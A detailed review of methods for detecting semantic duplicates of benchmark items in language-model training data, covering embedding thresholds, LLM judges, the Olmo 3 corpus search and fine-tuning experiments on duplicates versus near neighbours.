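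These scores mainly measure the judge, because the researchers supplied ready-made pairs. They are weak evidence of how often the search would find a duplicate among millions of training items. Ranking handles low similarities better than a fixed threshold does, because a Chinese copy with a cosine similarity of 0.3 still reaches the judge if few unrelated items score higher.

Developers now use versions of this method. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a compact language model, searched the model's fine-tuning data for items with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a benchmark question. An LLM judge and then human inspectors checked the matches, counting an item as contaminated only if it had the same meaning as the benchmark question and tested the same thing. This procedure should remove many false alarms, but it misses any duplicate with a similarity below 0.8.

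Judges also make mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues compared their judge with 190 human labels. It identified at least 96% of equivalent pairs, but when one problem was only part of the other, it missed 16.5% of the pairs for the simple Python tasks and 30.4% for competition programming problems.

### Harder pairs

The 2023 comparison was easier than a real search. Random pairs of questions seldom have much in common, whereas a search of a large corpus returns the unrelated items that look most like the test item. Half of the pairs were duplicates, a far higher share than in a real corpus. The copies also kept the original story and numbers, unlike the baker version of the candle problem. But the embedding models were small and are now old, so current models may miss fewer copies.

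Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, tested detectors on synthetic training data, written by a language model. On paraphrases by GPT-4, embedding similarity scored an F1 of 0.695 and the LLM decontaminator 0.81. On what Mehta calls semantic contamination, n-gram overlap scored 0.165, embedding similarity 0.49 and the LLM decontaminator 0.55. The abstract gives the range for existing methods as 0.17 to 0.49, which omits the LLM decontaminator's 0.55. Mehta's own method, which adds clustering and a comparison of reasoning steps, scored 0.755.

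Mehta generated the "semantic" items by topic, for example as similar types of mathematics problem, and excluded direct paraphrases. Many of them may therefore share only a domain with the test item, and a judge looking for rephrased copies should reject those. The low scores therefore do not show that detectors miss semantic duplicates at that rate. Some of the figures are also puzzling. The best existing method has an F1 of exactly 0.490 on all three benchmarks, and embedding similarity scored lower on exact copies (0.52) than on paraphrases, although an exact copy passes any similarity threshold.

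In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) ran a more careful test with pairs from real data, comparing 16 collections of mathematics training problems, about 1.67 million items in all, with six benchmarks. A pipeline proposed pairs that shared wording or had a cosine of at least 0.8 under Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a 2025 embedding model. Two reviewers then labelled 594 of these pairs without seeing the scores. They agreed on 89.4%, and a third review settled the rest. The non-duplicates in this sample are hard to tell from duplicates because the search had already picked them as possible matches.

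Before seeing any labels, Xin set a target of 90% precision and five thresholds to test. On the 448 pairs set aside for choosing a threshold, none of the five exceeded 22%. The results on the other 146 pairs, which came from different training collections and benchmark questions, were better but still below the target:

| Rule for removing a training item | Precision | Recall among proposed pairs |
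|---|---|---|
| Cosine of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Cosine of at least 0.85 | 28% | 97% |
| Cosine of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Cosine of at least 0.98 | 70% | 30% |
| Matching plus an LLM judge | 98% | 98% |

The low precision at 0.98 comes from shared wording rather than the embeddings. Every cosine rule in the table also removes items that share enough wording with a test item, and at 0.98 this wording rule accounts for all the false alarms. The embeddings added little at that threshold. They raised recall from 26% to 32% on the larger set of pairs and did not raise it on the smaller one.

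Xin also sampled 80 training items and had reviewers check every proposed match for each, since an item wrongly matched to one test question might still duplicate another. The 0.80 rule removed 59 of the 80 items, and 52 of those removals were mistakes. The rule with the judge removed six. The reviewers confirmed no mistakes among them but could not settle one case.

The definition of a duplicate affects these numbers. Xin counts it as a mistake to remove a problem that shares another's template but has different numbers and a different answer. Yang and colleagues found GSM8K training and test problems that differed only in names and numbers, and left open whether these count as duplicates. Many such problems could be semantic duplicates under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, which would raise the precision of the cosine rules.

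Recall is less certain than the table suggests. The 99% recall at a threshold of 0.80 is almost guaranteed, because most pairs were included in the sample for scoring at least 0.80. If a duplicate scored 0.7 and shared little wording with the test item, the reviewers never saw it. Xin's results are therefore much stronger evidence about false alarms than about misses.

### Retrieval with recent embedding models

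Tests that hide a known equivalent among other texts measure this kind of recall more directly. Three studies from 2026 did so for mathematics:

- Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026), in *MathNet*, had a language model disguise olympiad problems at three levels. In one of the heaviest disguises, a question about the divisors of n became a story about arranging theatre seats. They hid the disguised versions among 117,088 texts, including near-misses: slightly edited problems that are no longer equivalent to the original.
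- Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, collected 270 pairs of equivalent statements from different fields of mathematics, such as one definition in the language of set theory and another in that of category theory.
- Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, used olympiad problems that different countries had printed in different languages, so no language model had written the duplicates.

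| Test | Embedding model | Equivalent ranked first | Equivalent in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, all levels | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 5.9% | 72.1% |
| Wen and colleagues, all levels | gemini-embedding-001 | 4.6% | 80.7% |
| Wen and colleagues, hardest level | gemini-embedding-001 | 0.01% | 53.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | Octen-Embedding-8B | 25.0% | 77.4% |
| Ye and colleagues | llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 2.8% | 19.3% |
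| Habibullah and colleagues | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 84.7% | Not given |

Wen and colleagues conclude that embedding models fail to capture mathematical equivalence. Habibullah and colleagues object that the design of the hardest level almost guarantees a near-zero score for ranking the true equivalent first. A near-miss differs from the original by a tiny edit, while the true equivalent has entirely new wording, so any model sensitive to wording will rank the near-miss higher. They consider top-5 and top-10 scores more informative.

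In a contamination search, a near-miss ranked first does little harm if the judge reads ten candidates, but it matters a great deal if the judge reads only one, as when Yang and colleagues searched some real datasets with k = 1. Even ten candidates would leave out almost half of the most heavily disguised problems.

Results on translated olympiad problems revise the 2023 finding on Chinese copies. A strong multilingual embedding model ranked the matching problem first more than 90% of the time, while BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, did so 10.7% of the time. The test included no similar but different problems, and the researchers had found the pairs partly through shared formulas, which makes them easier to match. On 125 problems reprinted in the same language, the model in the table ranked the duplicate first 62.4% of the time.

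Embedding models still have difficulty matching texts whose terminology differs greatly. Ye and colleagues found that statements clustered by the field whose vocabulary they used rather than by mathematical meaning. In *PTEB* (2025), average scores fell on 18 of 20 standard embedding tests when a language model paraphrased the texts, which suggests a similar dependence on wording.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, with llama-embed-nemotron-8b, the weakest model in the table. It placed only 19.3% of the equivalent statements in its top 10, from a pool of 540. It did much better at finding duplicate questions on a mathematics forum, scoring 0.73 on a ranking measure against 0.86 for the best model, so its failure on abstract definitions may not extend to programming tasks.

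## Searches of real training data

In a real corpus, nobody knows beforehand which items duplicate a test item, so someone has to read the pairs that a search returns. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for the public training data of the language model Olmo 3, searching more text than earlier studies of semantic duplicates had.

### The Olmo 3 search

The researchers embedded a 1% random sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of the data its developers used for fine-tuning. This came to about 260 gigabytes, or roughly 350 million chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens each. The fine-tuning data accounts for only about 4 gigabytes of the total. They looked for duplicates of four benchmarks:

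- MBPP, 257 Python tasks for beginners, such as computing the volume of a sphere
- CodeForces, 468 problems from programming competitions, with much longer descriptions
- MuSR, 250 long murder mysteries that a language model wrote from logical outlines
- ZebraLogic, 1,000 puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues

For each MBPP and CodeForces item, the researchers ranked the chunks in each of five datasets (two for pretraining and three for fine-tuning) by cosine similarity and kept the top 0.1%. They then took either the 100 closest of these chunks, which finds more duplicates, or a random 100, which gives a better estimate of how common duplicates are. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, classified each item-chunk pair, and a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, reviewed the pairs it accepted.

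| Chunks checked for each item | MBPP items with a semantic duplicate | CodeForces items with a semantic duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match only | 90% | 28.4% |
| 100 closest matches in each dataset | 100% | 75.9% |
| 100 random matches from the top 0.1% of each dataset | 99.6% | Not given |

On CodeForces, a check that looks only at the nearest neighbour would miss the duplicate for about 63% of the problems that have one among their 100 closest matches.

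Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, and they probably missed some duplicates. On the 190 pairs they labelled by hand, the judge often missed cases where the test problem was only part of the training problem. They also searched only 1% of the pretraining data. If a test item has ten duplicates in the full pretraining data, a 1% sample has only about a 10% chance of containing any of them.

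But the judges' errors could also have inflated the CodeForces figure. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the hand-labelled non-duplicates, depending on their type. The second should have removed many of these errors, but its own error rates weren't published. Each problem had up to 500 candidates. If the two judges together wrongly accepted 0.1% of non-duplicates, and their errors were independent, a problem with 500 candidates and no duplicates would still have a 39% chance of appearing to have at least one. MBPP is much less exposed to such errors because the search found tens of duplicates for a typical task.

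The other two benchmarks, MuSR and ZebraLogic, gave different results. For MuSR, the highest similarity was around 0.4, and the researchers found no duplicates or similar mysteries when they read the top matches. This is fairly good evidence that the fine-tuning data, which they searched in full, contains none. The evidence is weaker for the pretraining data because they searched only a 1% sample, but if all 250 mysteries had appeared there once, scattered among other documents, the sample would have had a 92% chance of containing at least one. For ZebraLogic, the search found many exact copies, and most of the other close matches were far easier puzzles of the same kind.

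### How the duplicate rate rises with similarity

In the random samples from the top 0.1%, fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The duplicate rate in this corpus rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7. Above 0.8 it was between 60% and 85%, with more uncertainty because few pairs were that close.

A similarity of 0.8 was therefore fairly good evidence of a duplicate in this study, but in Xin's test on mathematics problems, a filter with a threshold of 0.8 was right only 16% of the time. The two studies used different embedding models, and Xin counted fewer kinds of pairs as duplicates.

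The same results are a reason not to treat every test item below 0.8 as clean. Suppose a search returns 1,000 pairs above 0.8, of which 70% are duplicates, and 20,000 pairs between 0.6 and 0.8, of which 40% are duplicates. The search would then have found 700 duplicates above 0.8 and 8,000 below it. These counts are invented, but very close matches are in fact much rarer than moderately close ones. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.5 to 0.6 for practical use, which would catch more duplicates but leave many more pairs for a judge to read.

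They also trained smaller language models on the judge's labels, as a possible replacement for similarity thresholds. On a validation set, their CodeForces classifier had a precision of 97% and a recall of 84%. But a quarter of the pairs in that set were duplicates, compared with about 0.5% of the candidates in the CodeForces search. If duplicates made up only 0.5% of the pairs and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 35%. The scores also measure agreement with the LLM judge, so they can't show whether the classifier learned the judge's mistakes.

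### How the definition affects the rates

Much depends on what the researchers counted as a duplicate. They had a language model sort all 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs, and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs, by the form of duplication:

| Relation of the training item to the test item | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
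| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same task in another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite task with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

If only copies, rewordings and translations of the same problem counted as duplicates, about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs would remain. For CodeForces, that is roughly 312 pairs, so at most two thirds of the 468 problems could have such a duplicate. The real share is probably much lower, because the problems with any duplicate had about three each. If these narrower duplicates were spread the same way, about a fifth of the problems would have one, compared with 75.9% under the broader definition.

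Some of the published examples are hard to dispute. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short function in the language C that uses the same formula. (The C version contains a bug: it divides 4 by 3 as whole numbers, which gives 1. The judge's instructions were to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.)

Other matches are more debatable. Another MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training problem is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The same algorithm solves both, but only after the solver thinks to replace each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1. The training problem doesn't include that step, which is arguably the hardest part of the test problem.

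The second judge's instructions were also looser than the paper's definition, which requires that learning to solve the training item be enough to solve the test item. The judge had to decide only whether the training problem gives significant insight needed for "a major part of the test problem". A pair could meet that condition even if a model that had learned to solve the training problem still had to work out a substantial part of the test problem.

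The broad definition is still useful when a benchmark is supposed to test whether a model can find an algorithm it has never seen, because a training problem with the same algorithm and a different story undermines that test. Such a problem is not evidence that someone leaked the benchmark, however. Many MBPP tasks, such as keeping only the even numbers in a list, are standard exercises that any large collection of code will include. The finding that every MBPP item has a duplicate is therefore better evidence of how ordinary the tasks are than of any failure by Olmo 3's developers.

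Earlier searches produced much lower rates. Yang and colleagues used their LLM decontaminator to look for rephrased HumanEval tasks in open datasets. In pretraining sets such as RedPajama and StarCoder-Data, they found rephrased versions of 8% to 18% of the benchmark's tasks. They searched samples of these datasets, checked fewer candidates per test item, and did not count different problems that use the same algorithm. Spiesberger and colleagues think their larger corpus and deeper search may explain part of the gap, and that the different benchmarks and definitions may also contribute. On CodeForces alone, checking the 100 closest matches instead of only the closest one raised the share of affected problems by a factor of 2.7.

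### The estimate of 4 in 10,000

The share of test items with at least one duplicate doesn't tell us how common duplicates are in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. The calculation has two inputs:

- The judge looked only at the most similar 0.1% of the training data, a fraction of 0.001.
- It classified 40% of the pairs sampled from that portion as semantic duplicates, a fraction of 0.40.

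Multiplying them gives 0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000. The estimate is conservative in one respect, because it leaves out any duplicates in the other 99.9% of the data.

The estimate of 4 in 10,000 is less conservative in how it combines the datasets. The researchers report 128,408 sampled pairs, almost exactly 257 tasks × 5 datasets × 100 chunks, which suggests that every dataset contributed the same number of pairs regardless of its size. If so, the three fine-tuning datasets supplied 60% of the sample, although they make up less than 2% of the text. If duplicates of MBPP tasks are more common in fine-tuning data, which contains many short programming requests, the rate for the whole corpus is below 4 in 10,000.

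Applied to all 350 million chunks, the estimate would imply 140,000 duplicates of each MBPP task, but the researchers describe finding between tens and about a hundred per task. The judge read only a few hundred chunks for each task, so the lower count doesn't refute the estimate, but most of the 140,000 duplicates are extrapolated. The estimate is more credible as a rate for fine-tuning data, which is how Spiesberger and colleagues use it when they train models on deliberately contaminated data. It also applies only to MBPP. For a typical CodeForces problem, the search found just a few duplicates.

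### False alarms in medical images

The number of images flagged can depend heavily on the embedding model. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* searched 1.85 million figures from medical articles for close matches to the images in SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans. The search used two versions of the SigLIP image embedding model, with a threshold calibrated separately for each. The smaller version flagged 19.8% of the SLAKE images, and the larger one flagged 4.2%.

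These percentages correspond to 19 images and 4 images. Together, the models flagged 20 different images and agreed on only three. Depending on which model they used, a researcher could have reported that a fifth of the benchmark was suspect or that hardly any of it was.

The researchers then compared each of the 20 images by eye with its nearest match. Each pair showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, usually a chest X-ray from the front. In 19 pairs, the anatomy, markings or dates indicated two different patients. The remaining pair might be a true duplicate. The researchers did the inspection themselves and note that a radiologist might judge some pairs differently.

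A stricter threshold would not have fixed this. The closest pair, with a cosine similarity of 0.988, showed two different patients, while the ambiguous pair was slightly further apart. The article figure in the ambiguous pair was also the nearest match for a second SLAKE image, which clearly showed a different patient. Some X-rays seem to be so typical that their embeddings lie close to those of many others.

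Neither model flagged any of the audit's control images, which were 2,000 paintings and 2,000 ordinary photographs. This suggests that the filter does not flag images at random, but it doesn't show whether the filter will confuse two chest X-rays. A better comparison is VQA-RAD, another medical benchmark, which the researchers consider clean. The larger model flagged 0.9% of VQA-RAD's 451 examples, close to the 1% that the threshold was meant to allow. The smaller model flagged 4.9%, almost five times the intended rate.

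The researchers conclude that SLAKE's images come from sources similar to those of the published figures, but not that models have memorized them. To check whether the flagged images were easier for four models, they compared the probability each model gave to the correct answer on 247 questions about flagged images and on the other 814 questions. The difference was small, and its direction varied by model. This comparison isn't fully conclusive, because the two groups contain different questions and may differ in difficulty.

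One of the four models, Qwen2.5-VL, showed signs of contamination on a test that uses no embeddings. It assigned SLAKE a higher probability in the published order than in almost all of 10,000 random orders, as expected if it had trained on the published file. The image search could not have detected this because it covered a public collection that developers often use, not the four models' actual training data.

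### False alarms in security and mathematics

Text produces the same kind of error when many documents share a vocabulary. The developers of a security model searched popular fine-tuning datasets for benchmark questions, using the threshold of 0.8 described above, and then had an LLM judge check matches. Their results in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* include the following:

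| Benchmark | Fine-tuning dataset | Items with a close match | Items with a match confirmed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric-500 (security) | Tülu 3 | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| SecBench (security) | Tülu 3 | 23.9% | 0.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | OpenOrca | 90.6% | 0.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Tülu 3 | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Tülu 3 | 100% | 46.3% |
| CTIBench-RCM (security) | Primus-Reasoning | 91.5% | 74.9% |
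| MATH (competition mathematics) | Open-Platypus | 99.8% | 91.0% |

For CyberMetric-500, the embedding search flagged 140 of the 500 questions, and the judge confirmed three of them. The developers attribute the rejected matches to shared terminology and to embedding models trained on too little security text to make fine distinctions. The lack of security text is probably not the full explanation, since the search flagged an even larger share of the school mathematics problems and the judge rejected most of those too.

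The last two rows serve as a check, because the datasets' creators disclosed that Primus-Reasoning and Open-Platypus contain material from these benchmarks. The search found the known overlap, and the judge confirmed most of it. But the flag rate alone would not have distinguished these cases from the others. The search flagged 90.6% of GSM8K in OpenOrca, where the judge confirmed almost none of the matches, and 91.5% of CTIBench-RCM in Primus-Reasoning, where it confirmed most of them.

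The gap between the last two columns may overstate the error rate. The developers say the judge checked a subset of the close matches, so it may not have checked some of the unconfirmed items. Judges can also miss duplicates, as the Olmo 3 study found.

Embedding searches can also uncover real problems, not just shared vocabulary. The judge confirmed a match in Tülu 3 for almost half of HumanEval's tasks, although searches for exact and partial copies had found none.

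Contamination is also harder to define for factual questions. One benchmark question asks how to prevent SQL injection, a common attack on databases. The matching training item asks for a short article on checking user input, and its model answer explains how this prevents SQL injection. The requests differ, but anyone who learned from the article could answer the benchmark question. We can compare programming problems by asking whether they need the same algorithm, but any text that teaches a fact also supplies the answer to a question about it. It isn't obvious why an encyclopedia article should count as study while a similar article in a fine-tuning dataset counts as contamination.

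### Thresholds used as certificates

Some researchers remove items above a similarity threshold and then report the remaining similarities as evidence that nothing leaked. *ThinkRetrieve* (Singh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) does this. Its method gives a language model solved examples while it works on a problem. At each step, the system searches a library for a similar problem and inserts that problem's solution into the model's reasoning. If the library contained the test problems, the model could copy the answers.

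To prevent this, the researchers started with about 600,000 synthetic mathematics problems and removed exact matches to the test items. They then removed every problem whose embedding, calculated from the question and solution together, had a cosine similarity above 0.90 to any test item. This left 309,609 problems. Afterwards, they measured each test item's nearest-neighbour similarity to the remaining library:

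| Similarity to the nearest remaining problem | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, question and solution | 0.866 | 0.843 |
| Maximum, question and solution | 0.897 | 0.891 |
| Maximum, question only | 0.898 | 0.891 |
| Test items above 0.90 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |

Singh and colleagues take this audit to confirm that neither copies nor near-duplicates remain. But the audit of questions with solutions could not have failed. Let D be the original library and τ the threshold. The filtered library D′ contains only those problems x for which:

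cos(E(t), E(x)) ≤ τ for every test item t

The highest similarity between any test item and any problem in D′ is therefore at most τ, whatever D contained. With a threshold of 0.95, the audit would again have found no test items above the threshold. The result shows that the filtering code worked, but not whether 0.90 was low enough to remove the duplicates.

The maximum of 0.898 comes from embeddings of the question alone. The filter used a different kind of embedding, so it did not guarantee that this figure would be below 0.90. But both kinds come from the same model, include the question text, and give almost identical results, so the question-only audit is hardly an independent test.

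The mean is more informative and less reassuring, because a MATH-500 problem still has, on average, a neighbour at 0.866, only slightly below the 0.90 cut-off. The filtering also removed nearly half of the candidate problems, far more than expected if the cut-off excluded only near-copies of a few thousand test items. Both facts suggest that 0.90 is within the normal range of similarities between mathematics problems for the embedding model, E5-Large. Parupudi found that even random pairs of texts have a mean cosine similarity of about 0.70 with this model.

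In the published examples, one problem above the removal threshold, with a similarity of 0.956, was the same geometry question as a test item except that it asked for an exterior angle instead of an interior one. A problem that stayed in the library, with a similarity of 0.898, asks for sin³θ in terms of sin 3θ and sin θ, while the test item asks for one coefficient when sin⁷x is written in the same way. Singh and colleagues kept this problem because the numbers and answers differ, but it demonstrates the technique that the test item requires. Under the broad definition in the Olmo 3 study, it could well count as a semantic duplicate.

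Such overlap is partly intended in *ThinkRetrieve*, since the method is meant to help a model by showing it similar solved problems. The researchers mainly need to rule out copied answers, and a further experiment gives better evidence for that than the similarity audit. They blocked every library problem whose final answer matched the correct answer to the test item. Accuracy stayed about the same, but it should have fallen if the model had been copying answers. The experiment covered only a subset of the harder MATH-500 problems and one small model.

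The similarity audit gives no figures for AIME 2025, the competition benchmark with the largest improvement. For SciQ, a set of science questions, the library was the benchmark's own training set, which Singh and colleagues say contains "substantial paraphrase-level overlap" with the test set. They did not filter it, so the SciQ gains of 0.6 to 2.1 points over longer reasoning without examples may come partly from questions that the library already answered.

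*IronLLM*, by contrast, used its threshold of 0.8 only to choose pairs for an LLM judge and human inspectors to check. It also removed the affected test items and scored the model again. The score changed by no more than 2.5 points on most benchmarks and rose slightly on several. Unlike the maximum similarity after filtering, the number of confirmed duplicates and the change in score could both have revealed serious contamination.

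Even so, a small change in score doesn't mean that the duplicates had a small effect on the items concerned. If a fraction q of the test items is contaminated, the change is:

original score − cleaned score = q × (score on contaminated items − score on clean items)

If 5% of items were contaminated, a model could score 90% on those and 40% on the rest, and its overall score would be only 2.5 points higher than its score on the uncontaminated items. That would still support the developers' conclusion that the duplicates they found had a limited effect on the reported results. But 2.5 points can change a ranking of small models. On MMLU, for example, IronLLM's base model scored 55.7 and Qwen3-0.6B scored 54.5.

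The comparison also treats the remaining items as clean. A test item whose training duplicate has a similarity below 0.8 would stay in both versions of the test and raise both scores. Any benefit that spreads from the contaminated items to others in the same benchmark would also raise both scores, because removing the contaminated items from the test does not remove what the model learned from their duplicates.

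## Training on duplicates compared with training on near neighbours

Researchers can count duplicates and near neighbours by searching a corpus, but to learn which of them raise benchmark scores, they have to train models on each kind of item and compare the results.

### Early experiments with rephrased test items

Yang and colleagues found in 2023 that training on reworded test items can greatly raise benchmark scores. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an open language model, on rephrased MMLU questions. Its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 85.9% when they reworded both the questions and the answer options, and to 89.9% when they reworded only the questions. Training on rephrased GSM8K questions raised the same model's accuracy from 28.7% to 95.3%. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval after training on rewritten Python solutions, but only to 48.2% after training on solutions translated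 into C.

These figures come from an extreme case. The models trained on a rephrased version of the whole test set, 16 times over for MMLU. Since every test item had a duplicate in the training data, the experiment couldn't show whether the models had learned particular items or had become better at the benchmark overall. It also had no comparison group trained on questions that were similar but not duplicates.

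### Comparing duplicates with neighbours

Spiesberger and colleagues designed their fine-tuning experiments to separate these effects. For each of three benchmarks, they did the following:

1. They split the benchmark into a "seen" half and an "unseen" half.
2. They fine-tuned copies of Olmo 3 Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on exact or semantic duplicates of the seen half.
3. They fine-tuned other copies on the items in Olmo 3's own training data that had the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark without being duplicates.
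4. They tested every model on the original items and on a control benchmark from a related field.

An item in the unseen half has no duplicate in the fine-tuning data, so any gain on it must come from training on other items. If the model improves on the unseen half but not on the control benchmark, the researchers call this shallow generalization.

Language models wrote most of the semantic duplicates. For MuSR, a model wrote new murder mysteries from the logical outlines behind the originals. In some versions, the researchers first changed parts of the outline that don't affect who the murderer is. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or replaced categories, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they used reworded tasks and new Python solutions.

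The table gives accuracy in per cent. Where the fine-tuning data contained no duplicates, the only score is in the "unseen" column.

| Benchmark and fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
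| Neighbours from supervised fine-tuning data | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| Neighbours from reinforcement learning data | – | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Semantic duplicates, reworded only | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Semantic duplicates, all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Neighbours | – | 22.9 | Not given |
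| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Neighbours | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The MuSR results are the clearest. Training on each kind of duplicate raised accuracy by about 20 points, as much on unseen items as on seen ones. Training on neighbours changed the score by less than 3 points, which is within the margin of error.

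On ZebraLogic, only training on exact duplicates helped much. Training on the most heavily altered semantic duplicates lowered accuracy by almost 9 points, and training on near neighbours lowered it by 14. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that combining all three changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the test.

### Whether similarity matters without duplication

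Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that topical similarity alone does not explain the gains. Their results support the narrower claim that the nearest non-duplicates in Olmo 3's training data did not help.

For MuSR, the near neighbours' similarity to the test items reached only about 0.4. The experiment therefore compared duplicates with loosely related text and did not test whether very similar non-duplicates raise scores.

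The unseen half comes closer to testing this. For each unseen mystery, the fine-tuning data contained no duplicate, only other mysteries from the same generator with the same structure and kind of question. Accuracy on these items still rose by about 20 points. So a model can improve substantially on a test item by training on material that doesn't duplicate it, if the material is similar enough in the right way. A useful further experiment would be to train a model on newly generated mysteries based on none of the benchmark's outlines. If it also gained 20 points, the benefit would come from practice on this type of problem and wouldn't require duplicates.

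The MBPP neighbours were much closer to the test items, but the differences in scores are too small to show whether training on duplicates works better than training on neighbours. On unseen items, training on semantic duplicates gave a score 4.8 points higher than training on neighbours, and each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Training on exact duplicates gave the same score as training on neighbours, 48.8%.

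The duplicates and neighbours may also differ in the quality of their answers, which would confound the comparison. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote step-by-step reasoning for the duplicates. If the neighbours kept their original answers from the corpus, the models trained on them had poorer examples to learn from. On MuSR, using GPT-4.1 mini instead of Opus to write the reasoning for duplicates lowered accuracy by four to five points. That is too little to explain the whole 20-point gain, but having no teacher model at all may have a larger effect than switching between two capable ones. On ZebraLogic, most of the neighbours were also far easier than the test puzzles, which could have taught the model to reason too briefly.

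Earlier training makes the results on two of the three benchmarks harder to interpret. Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, an error that its developers have since fixed, so the model had already trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles. Every MBPP test item also had a semantic duplicate in the corpus. This prior exposure could have hidden some of the benefit of adding more duplicates. MuSR doesn't appear to have this problem.

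The evidence that the gains were shallow also depends on the control benchmarks, and two of them were poor. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge tests science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval was a much better control, because it tests programming skills similar to those in MBPP and the model could already solve more than half of it. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself, so in this case the gain was not shallow. The new MBPP solutions had a comment explaining each line of code, which may have taught the model something about programming in general.

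### Evidence that similar material can raise scores

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects web pages as training data by their embedding similarity to benchmark questions. The researchers embedded a sample of 10 million web documents, along with questions from the training portions of ten benchmarks. They trained a small classifier to recognize the documents that ranked closest to any question, and used it to select 10% of the text in a much larger collection.

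Models with 7 billion parameters averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks after training on the selected text, compared with 64.8% with a strong existing filter and 63.3% after training on unfiltered text. The choice of target had much larger effects on individual benchmarks. In smaller training runs, models scored 53.0% on MMLU when the selected text was close to MMLU questions and 28.7% when it was close to HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion.

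Even the top-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest benchmark question. Most of the selected text can't have been duplicates, since it made up a tenth of a collection of trillions of tokens. A small number of duplicates could still have contributed to the gain. Removing documents that shared n-grams with the test sets lowered the average only from 62.5% to 62.3%, but this filter would have missed reworded questions.

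Selecting text close to the test questions gave 62.4%, almost the same as the 62.3% from selecting text close to the benchmarks' training questions. If duplicates of test items had produced most of the gain, targeting those items should have worked better, so duplicates are a less likely explanation. The comparison is not conclusive, because the classifier is coarse and may select nearly the same documents in both cases.

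The gains were partly specific to the targeted benchmarks. On 39 other benchmarks, the model trained on text close to the original ten averaged 44.2%, compared with 46.3% for the existing filter. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) independently reran the method and found a similar trade-off. The method beat random selection on seven targeted tasks in all four settings, but in the two settings with larger models it fell slightly below random selection when four other tasks were included in the average. This resembles shallow generalization across a group of benchmarks, which doesn't require duplicates of any test item.

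A similar kind of selection can also work in fine-tuning. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks from a pool of 5.8 million. They compared sample questions from each task with the pool, using vectors from inside the language model they were about to train. On GSM8K, accuracy was 33.9% with the selected examples and 17.4% with random ones. The average over all seven tasks was 50.5 with the selected examples and 40.7 with random ones.

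The benefit depended on the embeddings. With NV-Embed-v2, a dedicated embedding model that ranked first on a standard leaderboard at the time, the average was only 41.6. The neighbours that a leading embedding model ranks highest are therefore not necessarily the most useful for training. This experiment doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of duplication either, because the pool may have included reworded versions of test items.

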